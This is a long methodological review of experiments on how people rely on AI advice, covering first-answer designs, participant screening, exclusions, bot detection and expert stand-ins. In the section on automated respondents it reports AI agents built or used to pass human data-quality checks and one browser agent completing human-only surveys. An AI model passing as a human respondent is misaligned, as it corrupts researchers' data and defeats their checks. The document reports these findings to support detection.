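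People often cite this study as a reason to ask for a first answer, but it supports that design only weakly, because the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. People in the three designs identified the right ingredient about as often overall as those who saw the advice at once (57% against 56%). When the adviser was wrong, they were right more often (27% against 8%), so they must have done worse when it was right, by roughly 5 percentage points. They seem to have become more reluctant to follow the adviser whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if they were committed to their own answers or simply suspicious of the adviser. People with no adviser were right on 49% of the meals for which the advice was wrong, so wrong advice still did a good deal of harm under the three designs.

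The benefit looks much larger in *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), in which 130 participants tried two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who answered first and could then consult ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who could consult it from the start and 33.0% for those without it. But participants had to click to get help, and the help was always right. The answer-first group clicked about twice as often, which probably explains much of their advantage. The 41 people who could consult ChatGPT from the start made only 26 requests in total, so at least 15 of them never saw any advice.

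Attempting a puzzle may show people that they need help. That would be a useful finding about advice on request, but the experiment cannot measure over-reliance because none of the advice was wrong. The researchers also removed 17 people for inconsistent answers, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they hadn't, and three for inattention, which left groups of 39, 41 and 50. If each group started with 50, all the exclusions came from the groups with ChatGPT, which could bias the comparison with the group without it.

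### Commitment to the first answer

The clearest sign of commitment comes from a study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which radiologists judged whether each of 33 abnormalities was present in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, and eight answered before seeing them. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most of the 10,560 already matched the AI's, because a dog usually has few of the 33 abnormalities. When the AI disagreed with them, they revised about 5% of their answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, by comparison, online workers whose first answer was wrong switched to the adviser's right answer 59% of the time.

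On abnormalities that radiologists seldom dispute, the two groups compared as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI's findings shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy after answering first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flag apparently paid less attention to the AI whether it was right or wrong, but with so few people, both differences could be due to chance. Answering first also seemed to matter less when the stakes were higher. When the AI flagged a non-critical abnormality, 76% of those who saw the flag at once reported it, compared with 65% of those who answered first. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 67% and 65%.

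Radiologists in both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, so answering first did not slow them down, although it did slow Swaroop and colleagues' participants. This is only partly reassuring, because many of those who answered first spent little time on the AI's findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort. If so, the interruption may be part of the problem, and a researcher could try asking for a quick impression first instead of a complete diagnosis.

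*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer and stayed level after the explanation. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If someone with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, someone with a confidence of 4 would switch about a quarter of the time. A confident person may have good reason to keep their answer, so this doesn't prove that commitment to the first answer stopped people from switching.

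By the time participants saw the explanation, they had also answered the same puzzle twice, so an earlier explanation might have helped. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 100 new people in separate groups, who answered each puzzle only once. Explanations still gave no significant benefit over the AI's answer alone. In a third study, on verbal logic questions, a language model's explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, so the first result shouldn't be extended to other tasks.

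In the staged study, people closed about a third of the gap between their own accuracy and the 76% that the researchers had quoted for the AI. In the study with single answers, people with an adviser closed at least four fifths of the gap between unaided accuracy and the AI's 60%. This fits the idea that giving a first answer makes people hold on to their own view, but it is only weak evidence because the two studies also differed in their puzzles and in the AI's accuracy.

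A person's final answer can resemble their first even if they feel no commitment to the first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts' own earlier estimates had slightly more weight in their AI-assisted estimates than the AI's figures did. The experts apparently made the two estimates at least two weeks apart, so they probably remembered little of their first answers and read the image the same way twice.

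### The first answer as an intervention

A participant's first answer may not show what they would have done without AI, though many researchers treat it that way. In Green and Chen's experiment, people in the update condition made their first estimates with the same information on the screen as the group with no algorithm, yet they scored higher, at 0.772 against 0.750 in the release task. Green and Chen think people in the update condition had learned to judge later cases by seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier ones.

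This greatly affects how valuable the algorithm appears. In the release task, it raised scores by 0.010 if we compare people's first and final estimates, but by 0.032 if we compare their final estimates with those of people who never saw the algorithm. In the loan task the two figures are 0.014 and 0.056. Comparing each person only with herself would have missed more than two thirds of the improvement in both tasks.

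Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a general account of this problem. They define four effects at any point in a series of decisions:

- The global effect compares having the adviser all along with never having it.
- The immediate effect compares getting the adviser for the first time now with never having it.
- The habituation effect compares having it all along with getting it for the first time now.
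- The skilling effect compares losing it now, after having had it all along, with never having it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The high first estimates in Green and Chen's update condition look like a positive skilling effect, since people had learned something they could use unaided. A skilling effect could also be negative if people let the adviser do the work and their own skill declined.

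Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend giving some people the adviser throughout, giving others no adviser, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. A one-hour experiment about the order of advice will usually need only the groups that always or never have the adviser. The staggered groups are worth adding when the question is how people adapt, but they require more participants for the same precision.

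Varying when the same person sees the advice can also distort the comparison. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, some people without timers saw the advice alongside the case on some cases and after giving a first answer on others. They over-relied on the advice shown alongside the case more than people who always saw it that way (p = 0.001). Raji and Liu (2025) argue more broadly in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that design choices can induce biases that change the measured effect of a prediction.

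Asking only some participants for a first answer can also make groups unequal. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who were going to discuss it with a chatbot or another person first stated a non-binding preference. The control group decided without this step. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 in the control group, with no significant differences. But the people who got advice also considered the question twice, so any effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of being asked again.

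Maier and colleagues had a good reason to ask for a first amount, because it accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations that the type of adviser did not explain. Adjusting for it gives the same precision with less than a third as many people, though only for comparing the two kinds of adviser, because the control group had no first amount. However, if people stick to the first amount because they have stated it, asking for it also shrinks the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

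The way to find out is to use separate groups:

| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No adviser, one answer | How well people do alone |
| No adviser, two answers to each case | How much people improve by looking again |
| Advice with the case | How well people do when they see the advice immediately |
| First answer, then advice | How well people do when they answer first, and who changes her mind |

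Comparing the last two groups measures the effect of asking for a first answer. Comparing people who answer twice with an adviser to people who answer twice without one separates the effect of the advice from the benefit of a second look. If the budget covers only three groups, a study of how to order what appears on the screen can leave out the unaided group that answers twice.

Comparing separate groups doesn't show whether a particular person changed her mind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, so measuring it requires the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. In the paper's example, participants judge all 20 cases alone before they see any advice, so the AI can't influence their first answers. They then judge the same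 20 again with the AI. This makes the session longer. Participants have also had practice by the second round, so this design also benefits from a group that judges every case twice without AI.

Some measures also change meaning when people answer first. Green and Chen measured how much more the algorithm raised people's estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. This disparity was 0.38 when people saw the algorithm's estimate with the case and 0.07 in the update condition, where they answered first. However, the baseline in the update condition was each person's own first estimate, while the baseline for everyone else was the average of the group that had no algorithm. Part of the drop may come from this difference. A simpler measure, which needs no first estimate, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Answering first therefore probably reduced the disparity, but the size of the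 reduction is less certain.

### Mis-clicks and confirmation screens

If participants can't correct a first answer once they submit it, some of the recorded answers will be misclicks. Suppose a participant's own judgment matches the adviser's on 24 of 40 cases, but she clicks the wrong button on 2% of first answers. About once every two sessions, she will seem to disagree with the adviser at first and then adopt its answer. If she really does adopt the adviser's answer in 5 other cases per session, misclicks inflate its apparent influence by about 10%. This distortion is largest when real revisions are rare, as they were among the radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues.

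A confirmation screen that repeats the chosen answer will catch some slips, but it also gives people time to reconsider, and after twenty cases many will press "confirm" without reading. A separate "submit" button is less intrusive. The researcher can also let people undo a first answer for a few seconds, if the advice has not appeared yet. How often people do this in a pilot gives a rough minimum for the rate of slips. With a hard deadline, participants need to know whether the clock stops when they select an answer or when they submit it.

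The steps for making an answer final should be the same for every answer. An "Are you sure?" screen that appears only when participants reject the AI's recommendation puts pressure on them to accept it. Some workplaces require people to give reasons for overriding the AI, and a study of such a workplace should copy that requirement, but the requirement is then part of what the researcher is testing.

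The answer form should normally start blank. Fogliato and colleagues' form began with every abnormality marked absent and every likelihood at 0%. About three quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%, and nobody can tell how many of those were sliders the radiologists never touched. In one condition, Green and Chen filled in the algorithm's estimate in advance, so a participant who clicked through without reading would appear to rely completely on the AI.

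### Correction, second opinions and escalation

Outside the laboratory, a person with doubts about a case can often ask a colleague or pass it to someone senior. A locked final answer removes these safeguards, so a study may overstate how many errors would cause harm. For example, people in an experiment might follow wrong advice 40% of the time. If at work they referred half of those decisions to a colleague who caught 70% of the mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall to 26%. Researchers can't assume such figures, however, because people may not doubt the advice that misleads them.

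When people see the AI's advice may affect how often they want a second opinion. Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists to mark the findings on which they would consult a colleague. When radiologists reported a critical abnormality that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's findings from the start wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered before seeing them. These rates are imprecise, and no colleague gave an opinion. But if the difference is real, a study without this option would force more of the doubtful people in one group to choose a side, which would distort the comparison of over-reliance between the groups.

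Letting people request a second opinion may work better than showing them one on every case. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had online workers judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments with 428 and 516 people, always showing a second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance. In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could choose whether to see one. Those who requested at least one over-relied less than similar people without the option, and did not under-rely more. This held only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, and it is weaker evidence because people chose whether to ask.

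Giving participants an "I don't know" option can reveal effects that a forced choice hides. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. If everyone had had to answer, the researchers would have seen the effect on accuracy but not that people with an adviser had almost stopped admitting uncertainty.

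A researcher can keep a clear record and still let participants amend a decision or refer a case. She can lock the first submitted decision for the analysis, then open a separate stage for amendments and referrals, and report the results before and after that stage. Without a limit or penalty, participants will refer everything difficult. In a 40-case session, for instance, she might allow five referrals and tell participants in advance what happens to a case they refer.

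## Training and screening participants

Rules about deadlines, locked answers and referrals only work if participants understand them. Otherwise the researcher may record confusion as over-reliance or under-reliance.

Most researchers prepare participants in roughly the same order: instructions, a worked example, practice cases with the answers revealed, a quiz about the rules, and attention checks. Many also use the later steps to exclude people. This gives cleaner data but changes whom the results describe, and excluding people at the wrong moment can create a false difference between groups.

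### Instructions and practice

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used the same income task as Tsuchiya and Baba. Its tutorial explained each fact in a person's profile and graphed how income varied with it. Participants then answered two attention checks and saw two training examples with the correct answers. They judged 20 cases alone, and most then judged another 20 with an AI's help.

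A tutorial has to cover the task, the screen and the adviser. Participants need to know what each piece of information means and what counts as a right answer. They should complete at least one full practice trial, including any timer, so that they don't spend the first real cases working out when the clock stops. They also need to know roughly how accurate the adviser is and what information it uses. If it uses information that participants can't see, they have more reason to follow it when it disagrees with them. If the tutorial leaves this out, participants' reliance on the adviser will be hard to interpret.

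A pilot shows how much practice people need. If they take a median of 70 seconds on the first case, then 52, 43, 41 and 40 on the next four, they have mostly stopped getting faster by the fourth case. With only one practice case, much of that learning would happen during the measured trials. Feedback during practice is useful even if the main task has none, because it lets people correct misunderstandings before those trials begin.

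The kind of practice participants get can change an experiment's result. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people learned an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Those who received early guidance on how to use the AI worked with it more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher. A study of a workplace should therefore give participants about as much training as the staff there get.

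### Giving away the hypothesis and setting trust in advance

A tutorial that warns people to check the AI carefully, or a consent form that describes the study as research on "blind trust in AI", is already an intervention against over-reliance. Participants who guess what the researcher hopes to find may try to produce that result. It is safer to give every group the same plain statement, such as "The AI is right on about 80% of cases like these, and you make the final decision." At the end, the researcher can ask participants what they thought the study was about and compare the answers between groups.

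Quiz questions can also hint at how participants should behave. Asking whether they can change their answer after seeing the advice checks an important rule, but it may suggest that they should change it. Asking which of their two answers counts towards the bonus checks much the same thing and is less suggestive.

Practice with the adviser also affects how much participants trust it. If each participant practises on five random cases with an adviser that is right 80% of the time, about 33% will see it get all five right and about 26% will see it make two or more mistakes. Participants will then start the main task with different opinions of the same adviser. To prevent this, the researcher can show everyone the same five cases, with one wrong recommendation after the first case. One error in five matches the stated accuracy and shows participants that the adviser can be wrong.

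### Levelling skill with AI

People differ in how well they use AI, which matters most when the adviser is a chatbot and the quality of its help depends on what they ask. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. Random assignment balances skill on average, but the studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. With about 55 people in each group, one group can easily end up with more experienced users.

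The interviewees mentioned four ways to deal with this:

| Approach | What it achieves | What it does to realism |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only people with a certain level of skill | Less variation between participants | The results describe skilled users only |
| Draw lots separately among beginners and experienced users | Every group gets the same mix | None is lost |
| Train everyone before the task | Beginners catch up somewhat | Suits workplaces that train their staff, but may exaggerate the benefit elsewhere |
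| Measure skill and adjust for it in the analysis | Corrects for chance differences between groups | None is lost, though a short questionnaire measures skill poorly |

Randomly assigning participants to conditions separately within each skill level is usually the best choice, because it makes the comparison fairer without changing who takes part. The researcher has to measure skill before the main task, since an hour with an adviser may change how skilled people think they are.

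Training everyone makes sense when the study is about future use of AI. Another interviewee complained that researchers confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they will use it after a few more years of practice. Researchers interested in both can train a random half of the participants and report each group's results separately.

### Quizzes and attention checks

A comprehension quiz tests whether participants understood the rules, and an attention check tests whether they are reading at all. A typical attention check looks like a question about favourite colours, but the instructions are to choose red and green regardless of preference.

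Both kinds of test misclassify some people. Suppose a quiz has three questions with four options each, and someone who understands the rules answers each correctly 95% of the time. If passing requires full marks, 14% of people who understand the rules will fail. With a second attempt, only about 2% will fail if their slips are independent, while someone guessing at random has a 3% chance of passing. Prolific requires researchers to give people a second attempt at comprehension questions, which seems sensible given these figures. The second attempt should use reworded questions, or people can pass by eliminating the options they have already tried.

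*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) shows how many people a strict standard can exclude. In one experiment it reanalyses, participants read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right at the first attempt, but only 66% got all three right.

In experiments with AI advisers, attention checks should have nothing to do with the advice. If a researcher included a few very easy cases on which the adviser is obviously wrong, and excluded anyone who followed it, she would be removing the participants who over-rely most and then reporting that over-reliance is low. Excluding anyone who agrees with the adviser on every case creates the same problem.

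### Exclusion before assignment

Suppose that 21% of people fail the practice cases and go home. This is close to the 44 of 207 whom Swaroop and colleagues turned away from one of their experiments (in the other it was 75 of 403). The people who pass follow 40% of the wrong advice they receive. If those who failed would have followed 60% of it, the rate for the whole group would be:

0.79 × 40% + 0.21 × 60% = 44.2%

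The 40% figure is correct for people who can pass the practice, and random assignment among them still gives a fair comparison. The more useful figure depends on the workplace. A hospital that trains its staff until they pass a test should use the 40%, but an office that installs the software on everyone's computer should use the 44.2%.

A treatment's effect can also differ between the two populations. If a timer raises over-reliance by 10 points among people who pass and has no effect on people who fail, its average effect on the whole group is 7.9 points.

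The 60% in this example is a guess, because nobody saw the people who failed do the main task. If we assume nothing about them, the rate for the whole group could be from 31.6% to 52.6%. To narrow that range, the researcher can let a random third of those who fail continue to the main task, for the same pay, and analyse them separately.

Published exclusion rates vary a lot. Ma and colleagues removed 4 of the 293 people who finished, or about 1%, for failing attention checks. Tsuchiya and Baba removed about 5% of those who finished, and Swaroop and colleagues lost about a fifth of their participants during practice. Ma and colleagues' low rate doesn't mean their sample was the most representative, because it omits the people they ruled out at recruitment. They excluded most people by accepting only Americans with a bachelor's degree, English as a first language, a desktop computer and an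 approval rate of at least 99% on earlier studies.

The tests also differed in difficulty. Ma and colleagues checked whether people had read the tutorial, while Swaroop and colleagues had participants solve logic puzzles. A high failure rate can also be a sign of bad instructions. If a fifth of the people in a pilot fail, the researcher should rewrite the tutorial and try again before accepting the loss of that many participants.

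### Exclusion after assignment

Now suppose the check comes during the main task, after half of the participants have started working with a timer. The two groups contain the same mix of people as before, and the timer has no effect on how anyone uses advice. Everyone in the untimed group passes the check, but the 21% of the timed group most prone to over-reliance fail it because they are hurrying. If the researcher drops them, over-reliance is 44.2% in the untimed group and 40% in the timed group. She will conclude that time pressure makes people rely on the adviser less, when it only changed who stayed in the data.

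A manipulation check asks whether participants noticed or understood what the experimenter varied, such as whether they saw a timer. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show that dropping participants who fail can seriously bias the results, although the practice is common across the social sciences. They recommend focusing on what can be learned from the data without dropping anyone. Dropping people can cause bias even when both groups fail at the same rate, because different kinds of people may fail in each. For example, slow readers might fail the check when there is a timer, and bored people when there isn't.

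Screening participants does not bias the comparison between groups if it happens before their experiences begin to differ, even if they have already been assigned. Ma and colleagues recruited 60 people for each group, but their attention checks came before the groups used different interfaces, so the interfaces could not have affected who failed. This is harder in a study of time pressure, because people have to practise with the timer they will use. The researcher can first screen everyone on identical practice cases without a timer, then assign the groups and give each its own practice without excluding anyone at that stage.

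People may also quit after assignment, which screening can't fully prevent. The plan in *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, excludes people only if they fail attention checks given before the treatment. It then tests whether the groups lose people at different rates, and if the difference is significant, it adds reweighted results and "trimming bounds".

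Trimming bounds show how much dropouts could affect the result. Suppose 90% of the untimed group finish but only 80% of the timed group do. The researcher removes the most over-reliant ninth of the untimed finishers, so that both groups keep 80%, and compares over-reliance in the two groups. She then restores those people, removes the least over-reliant ninth instead, and compares again. Apart from sampling error, the timer's true effect on people who would finish in either group should lie between the two results. This assumes that the timer doesn't keep anyone in the study who would otherwise have left.

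Bounds take little work to calculate, so the researcher should report them whenever the dropout numbers differ noticeably, even if the difference is not statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, losing 10 from one and 18 from the other would not be a significant difference, but it could still distort the result.

Screening on attention checks doesn't isolate attentive people either. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which 376 people read a news article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. The article emphasised either public safety or free speech. Participants answered one attention check before the article and three after it, and 69% to 81% passed each one.

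| People included | Fall in support for allowing the rally, with the public safety article |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 36 percentage points |
| Those who passed the check just before the article | 41 |
| Those who passed all four checks | 40 |
| Attentive people, after correcting for errors in the checks | 48 |

The corrected figure comes from a method that uses three checks to estimate what share of participants were attentive. The method then divides the effect measured across all participants by that share, which here must have been about three quarters. The confidence intervals for all four estimates overlap, so the correction may matter less than it appears to in the table.

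The method assumes that the treatment has no effect, on average, on people who aren't paying attention. This is reasonable for a newspaper article, which can hardly persuade someone who doesn't read it. It is more doubtful for AI advice, because a participant who isn't reading the cases may simply copy any recommendation already on the screen. Showing the advice earlier could then affect her more than anyone else. The method also requires the three checks to fail for unrelated reasons, and that condition would not hold if a chatbot answered all of them.

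### Automated respondents and borrowed answers

Researchers who run studies online now have to consider whether their responses came from people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and instruction-following tasks, across 6,000 trials. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites similar findings by the recruitment company CloudResearch. The usual attention checks therefore don't catch capable AI agents, although they still catch careless people.

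Such agents still seem to be rare on the better platforms. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

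*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6 to 41% of participants failing its AI detection tests on seven platforms. Only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed. But people probably concentrate better when watched in a room than at home, so some of the participants who failed online may have been distracted humans.

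A human participant can also ask a chatbot for answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions to studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of all submissions involved it. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. This is the best evidence available because the researchers observed ChatGPT use directly, but most of the workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't observe.

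Workers risked little by using ChatGPT, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision in studies known to prohibit AI. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In most experiments with AI advisers, people answer by clicking a button, so the detector would miss nearly all AI use.

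A participant who consults a chatbot in another window has a second adviser that the researcher doesn't know about. If 5% of participants do this and the chatbot is always right, a true over-reliance rate of 40% will be measured as 38%. This error is small, but it may not affect all groups equally. People with ten seconds per case have no time to consult a chatbot, whereas people without a deadline do. The measured rate would then be 38% in the untimed group and 40% in the timed group, even if the deadline had no effect.

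### Which checks still work

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested several checks in a survey of 250 people about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if someone admitted it or repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere. In the basic survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They could not confirm these suspicions, so the figures are approximate.

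In February 2026, they also tried three AI agents that can operate a web browser. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Gemini also refused, but Perplexity completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one of their checks, which the Survey Data Quality Lab describes, people have to type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the pass rates.

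| Check | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typing numbers from a video | 98% of Prolific participants passed, but only 17% of AI agents | Agents may soon learn to do it |
| Recording pasted text | Xu and Malkin found it the most useful sign of AI use | Needs at least one open-ended question |
| Asking whether people used AI, without a penalty | Browser agents admitted it in 61 of 63 completed surveys | Every Prolific participant denied it, including those who had raised suspicion |
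| Comprehension question | 67% of suspected AI users passed, compared with 91% of others | Also excludes honest people who misunderstood |
| Following a written instruction | Westwood's agent almost always passed | Catches only careless people |

*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes another visual check, in which people find a value hidden in a moving image. All but one of 182 managers recruited through Prolific solved it, in about 11 seconds on average, so it is little burden for honest participants.

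Some obvious ways to deal with participants who use AI work poorly. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users took no less time than others, so excluding the fastest participants won't remove them. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were useless, with answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

A sensible minimum for an experiment with an AI adviser is to ask participants not to use other AI, run a video check before assignment, and end with one open-ended question about how they decided when to follow the advice. The answers are useful in themselves, and the researcher can also record whether participants typed or pasted them.

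Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting in two stages. Participants first complete a short baseline study, and the researcher invites only those who provide good data to the main one. Because a few workers accounted for most of the AI use that Sehgal and colleagues observed, this screening could remove much of it if the baseline study identifies those workers. It would also narrow the population studied even further.

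### What to report

Readers need to know how many people were left at each stage, in each group. Here is an invented example for a study of a timer:

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Started the practice | 500 in total | |
| Passed and entered the draw | 395 in total | |
| Assigned to the group | 198 | 197 |
| Finished | 192 | 181 |
| Failed an attention check during the main task | 6 | 15 |
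| Over-reliance among everyone who finished | 41% | 50% |
| Over-reliance without those who failed the check | 40% | 48% |

The timer raises over-reliance by 9 points among everyone who finished and by 8 points when people who failed the check are excluded, so the conclusion doesn't depend on excluding them. The 9-point figure should be the main result because the timer may have caused some of the failures. It should be reported with trimming bounds because 16 people in the timed group dropped out before the end, compared with 6 in the other group.

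Researchers should write down every exclusion rule before collecting data, and publish the exact wording of each check along with the filters they set on the recruitment platform. They should report the results of automated checks in the same detail. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in two countries, reports each check separately by country. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged 15 participants in the United States and one in Britain as likely bots, while Prolific's own check flagged none in the United States and two in Britain. Bot detectors can evidently give different results, so if researchers report only that they "removed bots", readers can't judge which participants were excluded.

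## Recruiting professionals or stand-ins

Screening can remove people who can't do a task, but it doesn't give online workers a radiologist's expertise. The researcher has to choose between professionals, who are scarce and expensive, and participants who stand in for them.

Members of the public can stand in for professionals if the screen shows everything needed to judge a case and a short tutorial can teach them to judge it well. Even then, stand-ins are better for comparing two versions of a screen than for estimating how often professionals make mistakes. They are a poor substitute when the job takes years to learn, or when the study makes claims about how professionals weigh advice against their own expertise.

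Researchers often choose stand-ins because they are easy to recruit, and this affects which tasks they study. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that an AI relied on. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject. About 69% used images that laypeople can easily classify, such as everyday objects.

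### The same inspection task for factory workers and the public

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI's quality score for each product, and a random half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The researchers then gave the same task to online workers from Mechanical Turk, 288 of whom saw either the score alone or the score with the heatmap.

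| | Factory workers | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the score only | 88.6% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 87.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled, score only | 86.4% | 65.8% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 79.1% |

(Accuracy here is the average of two rates, one for defective products and one for faultless ones.)

The heatmap raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers and 6.3 among online workers, so a company choosing between the two screens would have made the same choice from either group's results. But the online results would have led the company to overestimate how often its staff accept wrong predictions. With only the score, online workers accepted them 34% of the time and factory workers 14%.

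Online workers could do this task because each product they inspected appeared next to a picture of a faultless one. Senoner and colleagues did not give them chest X-rays, because healthy chests differ too much for a reference picture to help. In a separate experiment, 113 radiologists read X-rays with AI predictions, shown with or without a heatmap. The heatmap improved their accuracy, as it had for the factory workers. But the radiologists overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions with the heatmap (51%) than without it (58%), whereas the factory workers overruled more. Professionals in one job can therefore be poor stand-ins for those in another.

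### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. A larger comparison of professionals and the public began with this study, which covered only the public.

Horowitz and Kahn had several reasons for recruiting the public instead of professionals. Fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, so the study did not need national leaders. Professionals from nine countries would have been hard to recruit and compare, and their training might have obscured differences between countries. Horowitz and Kahn also cited research in which experts' decisions were little better than the public's, and saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task.

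The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They judged five practice cases without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
3. They then judged ten cases, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. The first five were easier. In the harder five, the researchers could hide one of the features completely, so participants could not always work out the answer.
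4. After each first answer, an adviser identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. The screen described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or switch.
5. About one case in nine was a control trial. Participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer became final.

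Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. People with very little knowledge or experience of AI switched their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. This rose to about 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers interpret the peak as over-reliance by people who know a little about AI. But the figures include switches after both right and wrong advice, so they measure willingness to change an answer rather than mistakes.

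In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice cases identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of the analysed trials | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
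| Right AI advice "rejected", as a share of the analysed trials | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of wrong-advice trials, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less likely than similar members of the public to over-rely on advice, but just as likely to reject good advice. The data reasonably support the first conclusion, but not the second.

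### Why the percentages differ

The table gives two rates for following wrong advice because their denominators differ. The 702 members of the public judged 3,510 easier cases. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 of these cases should have included it. The table lists 1,592 trials, which is close to that number, so these trials must include right advice as well as wrong.

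About half of the advice was wrong, so the rate on wrong-advice trials should be about twice the rate on all trials. That gives 18% for the public (143 out of roughly 796) and 8% for the cadets (20 out of roughly 258). These figures are close to the adjusted rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, which come from a statistical model of 870 wrong-advice trials across both groups. The adjusted rates are the better ones for comparing over-reliance with other studies.

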